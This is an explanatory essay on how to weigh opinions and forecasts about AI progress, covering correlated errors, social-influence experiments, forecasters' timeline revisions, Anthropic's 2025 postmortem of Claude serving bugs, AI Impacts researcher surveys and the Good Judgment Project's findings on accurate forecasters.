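If the errors in 1,000 opinions have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the average of those opinions is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Each person's error can be treated as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part, and a correlation of 0.2 means that the shared part accounts for 20% of the variance. Averaging 1,000 opinions almost eliminates the personal part but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average still has about a fifth of the error variance of a single opinion.

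The first ten opinions are worth 3.6 independent ones, and the next 990 add only 1.4. Even a million would be worth slightly less than five independent opinions.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and at 0.01 a thousand opinions would be worth 91 independent ones. The correlation is between people's errors, so agreement alone is not evidence of it. A thousand people might agree that a model is good because each of them tested it properly and it is good. But people who watched the same launch video, or took their view from the same popular reviewer, may all be wrong for the same reason.

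### Experiments on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects people's estimates. They split 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate ones earned less or nothing.

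Between estimates, the students saw none of the others' answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on the last two. The researchers varied which questions came with which information from group to group.

When students saw other answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also counted how many of the 12 estimates were too low and how many were too high, and took the smaller number. Six is the best possible result, and zero means everyone erred in the same direction. Seeing other answers lowered this number by about one and made the students more confident.

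But the students must have become more accurate on average. The average squared error of individual estimates equals their variance plus the squared error of the group's average, and the variance fell sharply while the group's error did not rise. Social influence instead misleads an outsider who sees 12 similar answers and takes the similarity as evidence that they are right.

The group's error even fell slightly, for a reason that might not apply to other questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high. For the murders question, the average first guess was 838 and the true number was 198. Students who had guessed too low saw an average that was much too high and raised their guesses towards the truth.

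*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) challenged the result with a similar experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. Students answered 16 questions alone, and some then spent 90 seconds discussing each one in an online chat with a group of eight to ten. After the discussion, their estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered again without discussion did not improve on any.

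This conflicts with the earlier experiment less than it seems to. Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individual students, and individual errors must also have fallen in Zurich. The students in Gürçay's study could exchange reasons as well as numbers, and their groups' estimates also moved closer together on more than 80% of the questions.

Later work examined when social influence helps the group as a whole. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that it reliably improved group estimates in networks where nobody had much more influence than anyone else. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that the effect of influence depends on how varied and accurate the group is at the start.

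*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first guesses were wildly high, giving some members extra influence tended to help, because the influential members were unlikely to have made those guesses, which would otherwise dominate the average. When the first guesses were more evenly spread, the extra influence tended to hurt.

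On social media, a few accounts reach far more people than the rest, so the favourable result for equal networks may not apply. It's also unclear how far any of these experiments apply to a verdict such as "flop", which isn't a number and which nobody is paid to get right, so we can't tell from them whether discussion makes opinions about AI better or worse. But in both the Zurich and the Pennsylvania experiments, discussion made opinions more alike, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it.

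### From disappointment to excitement

The mood in the autumn of 2025 was gloomy. Wiblin recalls that the public thought GPT-5 was a massive flop, although it was in line with the existing trend in capabilities. In October the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 similarly impressed tens of thousands of other programmers. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why so many experts had pushed back their AGI forecasts over the past year, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it.

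Several forecasters who publish numbers also changed direction. Ryan Greenblatt forecasts the full automation of AI research and development. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Forecaster | Forecast | In 2025 | In early 2026 |
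|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance of full automation by the start of 2029 | 25% in January, 15% after GPT-5 | About 26% |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029, at the end of the year | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Median date for an Automated Coder | Early 2032, at the end of the year | Mid-2030 |

Greenblatt explained the first change in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring a much bigger acceleration, with models completing half of eight-hour tasks by the time he wrote. That had not happened, so he gave less weight to the fastest scenarios. His probability of full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

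Greenblatt reversed the first change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). Several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months, as long as the AI could easily test its own work. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought the ratio was around 20. The post's main estimate rose from 15% to just under 30%, but the second figure is for a slightly easier milestone. He put the chance of the original milestone at about 26%.

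The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave partly similar reasons. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecast came from a detailed mathematical model, but one of its important inputs depended partly on an impression of a new release.

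A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that Greenblatt now seemed to expect full automation sooner than he had at the start of 2025, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters had only partly returned to their earlier dates. Wiblin's expected date for AGI moved about a year closer, which he thought was typical of the people he read. In its next update, the Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier.

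### Whether the forecasters overreacted

A forecaster who says 15% today should not expect to say 26% in six months, because if they expect new evidence to take them to 26% on average, they already have reason to say 26%. A good forecaster's revisions may be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction from what the forecaster already knows. If forecasts regularly fell after disappointing releases and then recovered, anyone could predict the recovery, which would mean the forecasters had been overreacting to the releases.

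A single reversal is much weaker evidence. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, half of all downward revisions would be followed by an upward one. Several forecasters reversed together, but that adds little evidence because they were watching the same models and reading each other's work.

The size of a forecaster's revisions also gives a rough test of whether their probabilities move too much. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their later revisions add up to p(1 − p) on average, or 0.188 for a starting probability of 25%. The sum includes the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known.

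Greenblatt's revisions of 10 and 11 points, squared and added together, come to 0.022. From 26%, later revisions should add 0.192 on average, for a total of about 0.214. That is 14% above the expected total, but luck can easily make a much larger difference. A forecaster who stayed at 25% until the answer arrived would end with 0.06 if the event didn't happen and 0.56 if it did.

Some of the movement may have been noise. Greenblatt wrote that his numbers changed when he thought about them more, and that he had moved moderately towards later dates in the previous week for that reason alone. If a forecaster's stated probability fluctuates around their considered view, the fluctuations will tend to reverse even if the forecaster responds correctly to news.

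The evidence that the public overreacted to GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that Greenblatt did. People called the model a flop even though it was in line with the trend, and opinion improved within three months, after people had used it for real work. One reader asked Greenblatt at the time whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap model rather than the best one it could build. But Greenblatt's argument relied on the whole year's progress, and the reader didn't offer a competing probability.

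The pessimism of 2025 had causes besides mood, including a mistaken argument about costs. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that much of the recent progress came from using more computing power on each question, and that this might soon make AI too expensive. Redwood Research later found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labour as the tasks got longer, and Wiblin then largely abandoned the argument.

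### When users complained and were right

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse. Complaints like this are common and hard to assess, because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, and people notice failures more once they expect them. This time the problem was real, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

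The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. The third sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

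Some of these symptoms were obvious, such as Thai text in the middle of an English answer, but most users would have found the effects of the routing error much harder to detect.

Suppose Claude normally fails on 20% of a user's requests and a misrouted request fails 40% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 20.2%, which no user could notice. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 23.2%. A user who makes 100 requests would then expect about 23 failures instead of 20, but would see 23 or more about a quarter of the time even with no misrouting.

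But the faults affected some users more than others. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up requests there too. In the same example, a user whose requests all went to the wrong server would see about 40 failures in 100, far more than luck could explain, while others would see no change. This is why Anthropic received what it called "confusing and contradictory reports", even though both groups could be describing their own experience accurately.

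The size of the problem also depended on whether one counted requests or users. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's notice that the Sonnet 4 bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests (*Anthropic status*). According to the later account, about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the routing error got worse, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. For a time, the number of complaints was a better warning than the tests.

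Users could not identify the cause. Anthropic said it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that, but the three faults are enough to explain the symptoms.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users again reported very different symptoms, because three changes had affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Willison (2026) described one of the causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had meant Claude Code to clear its earlier reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

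These users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but anyone who concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model was wrong, because the model had not changed. We can't estimate from these two cases how often such complaints are justified, since companies rarely publish an investigation that finds nothing wrong. In the 2025 case, Anthropic said that the most helpful reports described a specific change or an unexpected behaviour, or showed the same problem across different uses. An engineer can try to reproduce a stray Thai word or a forgotten instruction, but can do very little with a post that says only that Claude has become stupid.

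## Surveys in which AI researchers dated future milestones

The people who build AI systems know more about them than most users do, so they might be better at predicting what AI will be able to do and when. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI has since reached some of the milestones the researchers were asked about, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

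### Who answered, and what they dated

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied (21%). In 2022 AI Impacts received 738 replies from researchers who had published at the same two conferences, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that added four more venues and offered $50 for taking part. In that survey, 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached.

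The invitations were vague about the topic so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to reply. The 2016 respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations than a sample of those who didn't reply. But neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected human-level AI. Forecasts varied much more with where people had taken their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

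Each respondent dated four milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, drawn at random from a list of 32 in the 2016 and 2022 surveys and 39 in the 2023 survey. A milestone counted as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date for each milestone is when the average curve reaches 50%.

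Grace's team also asked, in two ways, when AI could replace people entirely. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The team told both groups to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
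|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Wording that moves the date by decades

In every survey, the dates researchers gave for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to do every job were at least 69 years apart. The two dates ought to be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks.

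The answers also depended on whether researchers gave a year or a probability. The next table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting, taken from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and, for 2023, from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Survey and question | Years until an even chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
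|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, all tasks | 40 | 10% | 30% in 40 years |
| 2016, all occupations | 90 | 0.01% | 3% in 50 years |
| 2023, all tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% in 40 years |
| 2023, all occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% in 50 years |

In 2023, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks gave a date 20 years away. Those who were asked for the probability by a given year put it at only 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking gives more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally, and their headline date of 2047 depends on that choice.

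The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to interpret, because the questions differed by more than one word. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for four particular jobs and named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. None of this explains why the median researcher in 2016 put the automation of AI research 50 years away, ten years after machines were expected to be able to do every task.

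Small differences in definition can also justify different dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent expected an even chance of automating 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Someone who reads "every task" loosely could therefore give a date decades earlier than someone who takes it literally, even if they agree about the future. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers put an even chance of human-level AI at 2060, but the survey defined it as "every or almost every task".

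Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski's own analysis combined the two questions and estimated a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. The researchers' estimates varied widely. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. When asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, 44% said "not much".

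### An accurate panel and a worse one

The shorter-term milestones are a better test, because many of them have been reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 panels' forecasts with events up to 2023. At first the 2016 panel looked very accurate. It had given even odds that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that AI managed it that year. It was also right about poker in 2019. Six milestones came earlier than the panel's even-odds date and six came later. Only one fell outside its 90% range, because the panel had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

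Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the same panel and judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine the panel would have expected by then. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if the panel had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

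But a score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.216 the panel would have got by giving all 32 milestones a 28% chance, the average implied by its expected total of nine. The panel was about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but its judgements about which ones barely improved its score. It had given eight milestones at least even odds, and four of those had been reached, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore's method rounded the panel's probabilities down, but this did little harm to the score, since drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead gives about 0.22.

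In the summer of 2022 Grace's team asked about the same 32 milestones again. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of them before the date by which the new panel had given them a 50% chance, and none after it. No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest of those dates was 2024. More worrying, the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If it had given every milestone a 10% chance, about three of the 32 should have come that early.

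Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel gave AI even odds of winning the World Series of Poker by 2027. It also gave even odds by 2025 for writing simple sorting code in Python and for sorting unfamiliar images into groups, though Alexander dates both to 2021. How soon the panel expected milestones barely correlated with how soon AI reached them (0.1 to 0.2).

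### What could have gone wrong in 2022

Respondents who were asked to date something AI could already do might have suspected a trick or assumed they had misunderstood. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Nobody could have thought those were trick questions, but the panel's answers ranged from four to ten years. By the survey's definition, the right answer was arguably zero, because a leading lab could clearly have reached all five milestones within a year. Since ChatGPT accounts for all five, the errors are closer to one surprise than to five separate mistakes.

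Reading the milestones strictly could excuse more of the answers. The Python milestone required a system to write a sorting program from a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, so asking a chatbot for a well-known program would not count. Another milestone required AI to explain its moves to a layperson's satisfaction in any computer game that a machine can play well. A careful researcher in 2022 could fairly have said that AI had done neither. Even people who set out to judge the milestones disagreed. Levermore did not count the history essay as achieved, and Alexander's two tables differ on whether AI had matched people at transcribing speech.

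However, a strict reading would also take away some of the 2016 panel's successes. If AI had not really mastered poker or history essays, the panel was too early in expecting poker by 2019 and history essays by 2023. We have to judge both panels by the same criteria.

Respondents may also have been inattentive. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and the four milestones each person received were often unrelated to their work. A specialist in computer vision might not have heard of Pluribus. If most respondents in 2022 were guessing about unfamiliar fields, the 2016 respondents probably were too, which would mean their good results owed little to knowledge of the specific milestones.

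The form of the question also affected researchers' forecasts for milestones. In 2016, those asked for a year gave a 50% chance of an AI song reaching the American Top 40 within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave only 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that asking for a probability implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier one for two. Levermore's good score for the 2016 panel covers only the half who were asked for years, because the first deadline put to the other half was not until 2026.

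Alexander suggests that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. "Five years" might mean that a problem is hard but people are making progress. Someone who always says five years will look brilliant if asked five years before the event and foolish if asked just before it. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone became three years later, halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away.

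That average combines two patterns. For the 11 milestones that the 2016 panel had expected within seven years, the median date moved five years later. For the 15 it had put exactly ten years away, the median date moved by only one year. The nearer milestones fit Alexander's suggestion better, but several of them had failed to happen on time, and any forecaster would have had to move those dates. The panels also brought some milestones much closer, moving the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027. Researchers do seem to like round numbers, since 22 of the 32 medians in 2022 were exactly five or ten years away, but they were not just repeating their predecessors' answers.

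### The belief that experts always say 20 years

People suspected long before these surveys that experts always predict AI will arrive a comfortable number of years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s, reducing each to a single date. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

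The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. The two groups came from a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

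Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show that any group was more accurate. People who already expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

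The tendency to say about 20 years survived in a weaker form, but it may partly reflect which predictions people publish. Someone who thinks AI is 150 years away has little reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this publication bias makes published predictions less than a decade too early, and that optimists' greater tendency to become AI researchers adds about two decades to the error. Surveys avoid the publication bias by asking people who would not have published a date. The 2016 panel gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks within 45 years, well outside the supposed range of 15 to 25.

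Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor predictions that doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. Experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of human-level AI get no such feedback. Grace's surveys did little to change that, because only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016 and so had earlier answers of their own to learn from.

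### What a survey median measures

A survey median summarises how a group of researchers answered one wording of a question at one time. The 2023 survey was large enough to measure the average answer quite precisely, but its margin of error covers only chance variation in who replied. If the wording makes everyone's date later, surveying more researchers would not reduce that error. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on full automation is so sensitive to wording that it is "undefined or unstable".

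Repeating the same question is more informative, because the effect of the wording should be about the same each time. The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, about fourteen months later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The half of the 2023 panel that gave probabilities tended to give later dates, but even they put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole panel in 2022. Researchers really had come to expect powerful AI sooner. But they changed their minds after seeing products that the public could also see, so the change is not evidence of unusual foresight.

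In one of its longest forecasts, the 2023 panel put even odds on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would have implied about a 7% chance of success within three years. It would be unfair to judge the panel by this milestone alone, since it stands out because it came so early. By 2023, Levermore had found that AI was ahead of the 2016 panel's expectations in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics.

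A newer panel seems to have underestimated progress in coding again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The problems change, and later sets may be harder.

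## The geopolitical tournaments that identified traits of accurate forecasters

Before AI researchers, political experts also forecast worse than their knowledge would suggest. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected political analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He started collecting predictions that he could check, and waited to see which came true.

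### Tetlock's political experts

The study ran from 1987 to 2003. Experts gave probabilities for events up to five years away, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Many of them did worse than random guessing, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). All the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models did better than the simple rules.

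Overconfidence can make an expert's forecasts score worse than guessing. Someone who answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always claims to be 90% sure has a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and doubt grand schemes. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on finding good forecasters, reports that foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation of roughly 0.3. Experts who often advised governments or gave interviews tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). This doesn't show that fame makes people overconfident, because journalists may prefer guests who sound sure. Experts who rated their own expertise as more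 relevant were not significantly better or worse calibrated.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a four-year forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, or whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt.

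*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides the main evidence on traits. It covers 743 volunteers and 199 questions from the first two years of the tournaments. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts until then. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. They also saw their own Brier scores and a public ranking of the best forecasters.

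The average volunteer had a Brier score of 0.15 (half the project's figure, which used Brier's original version), while giving equal odds to every outcome would have scored about 0.27. People could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with others' scores on the same question to keep anyone from looking skilled by picking easy ones.

Differences in accuracy between forecasters appeared early and lasted. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each attempted about 15 of those questions. The two groups' average scores stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions.

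At the end of each season, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them on elite teams for the next season. Mellers and colleagues left superforecasters out when they looked for traits of accurate forecasters, but including them did not change the results.

### What accurate forecasters were like

Before forecasting, the volunteers took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. The table gives the correlation of each trait or behaviour with accuracy, where a positive number means that people with more of it tended to be more accurate. The last column estimates how often the person with more of it would be the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasters, which would be 50% for a trait uncorrelated with accuracy. The estimate is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and assumes that the trait and accuracy both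 follow a bell curve.

| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, four tests combined | 0.22 | 57% |
| Political knowledge, two tests combined | 0.22 | 57% |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 | 53% |
| Calling oneself a fox | 0.09 | 53% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 66% |

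Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the most informative of the four tests, people completed visual patterns, and their scores had a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation for a numeracy test was only 0.09, but most people found that test so easy that it hardly distinguished between them.

These correlations probably understate how much intelligence matters in the whole population, because the volunteers were unusually intelligent. On the pattern test they averaged 8.6 out of 12, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. Height would similarly predict success poorly within a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall.

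The pattern test's correlation with accuracy also fell over time, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues thought practice might have reduced the advantage of intelligence, although the later questions were also different.

The political knowledge tests consisted of true-or-false statements about current affairs, for example that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Political knowledge helped forecasters about as much as intelligence did. The two were nearly unrelated among the volunteers, so each test provided information that the other didn't.

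Active open-mindedness, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and revise it, correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy than its reputation suggests. The project measured it by asking people how much they agreed with seven statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.9, so most people described themselves as very open-minded. A questionnaire may measure this disposition poorly, because someone can sincerely agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs and still not do it.

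The advantage of foxes largely disappeared in the tournaments. The correlation of 0.09 came from a single question asking people which animal they resembled, and Mellers and colleagues did not count it as significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein later used a ten-item scale with volunteers from all four years and found a correlation of 0.08, but this was a weak test because the scale's items correlated poorly with each other. Tetlock had also studied professional experts and measured their calibration, while the later studies mostly measured the overall accuracy of volunteers. Being a fox may still matter among professionals, but the idea is now famous, and people may call themselves foxes because they know that answer is flattering.

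### What accurate forecasters did

The volunteers' behaviour predicted their accuracy better than any test did. They made 1.58 forecasts per question on average, and those who made more were considerably more accurate. The number of forecasts per question accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlation), while intelligence accounted for only 5%.

However, some of that advantage comes from timing. In November 2011 the project asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. A person who forecast only in November lacked the next two months of news, while someone who forecast again in mid-January had an easier question. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, and it grew when they scored only the last ones. Frequent updaters therefore did better because they kept returning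 to questions as news came in, not because they started with better judgement.

Forecasters who made smaller updates also tended to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 volunteers who worked alone, dividing each person's questions at random into two halves. Those who made larger updates on one half were less accurate on the other, with a correlation of 0.45. Those who updated more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. But this doesn't show that people should make smaller updates, because someone whose first estimate is good needs only small corrections. Someone who starts at 90% and learns that they were wrong should make a large one.

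People who spent longer on a question before forecasting were also more accurate (0.30). This could reflect the benefit of thinking longer, greater interest in the task, or team discussions, since team members spent more time. Attempting more questions did not help.

Accurate forecasters also made use of small differences in probability. Kokotajlo reports that rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5% made them less accurate, but adds in a correction that the right figure may be 10%. If so, the difference between 62% and 58% contained a little information. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a forecast by at most five points, and would worsen the average Brier score by only about 0.0008 if the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Saying 63% instead of 60% is therefore more a sign of careful forecasting than a way to score much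 better.

In the book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock writes that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself. He says it is about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo could not find the data behind this claim or a definition of perpetual beta precise enough to measure. The published correlations show that updating is a much stronger predictor than intelligence, but they provide little evidence about self-improvement.

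### Training and teamwork

Correlations can't show what would happen if a poor forecaster started behaving like a good one. The evidence on training and teamwork is better because the project randomly assigned volunteers to them.

The training took about an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in them. Someone forecasting whether a leader will lose power within three months might first look up how often leaders in similar positions lost power that quickly. The training also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common errors such as wishful thinking. Other volunteers joined teams of about 15, who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

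The correlations with accuracy were 0.17 for training and 0.30 for being in a team. If half the volunteers were trained and half worked in teams, trained people were about 0.35 standard deviations more accurate than untrained people, and team members were about 0.63 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. According to Kokotajlo, training helped in all four years. Trained people also updated their forecasts more often, but this explained only part of their advantage.

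It is less certain which part of the training helped. When trained forecasters labelled the principles they had used in their written explanations, only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with accuracy. The forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this result is again a correlation. Working in a team also involved several things, including instruction in how to run a good team, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary group discussion would work as well.

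The first year began with 1,593 people, but Mellers and colleagues analysed only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. If training or teams affected who stayed, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways despite the randomisation.

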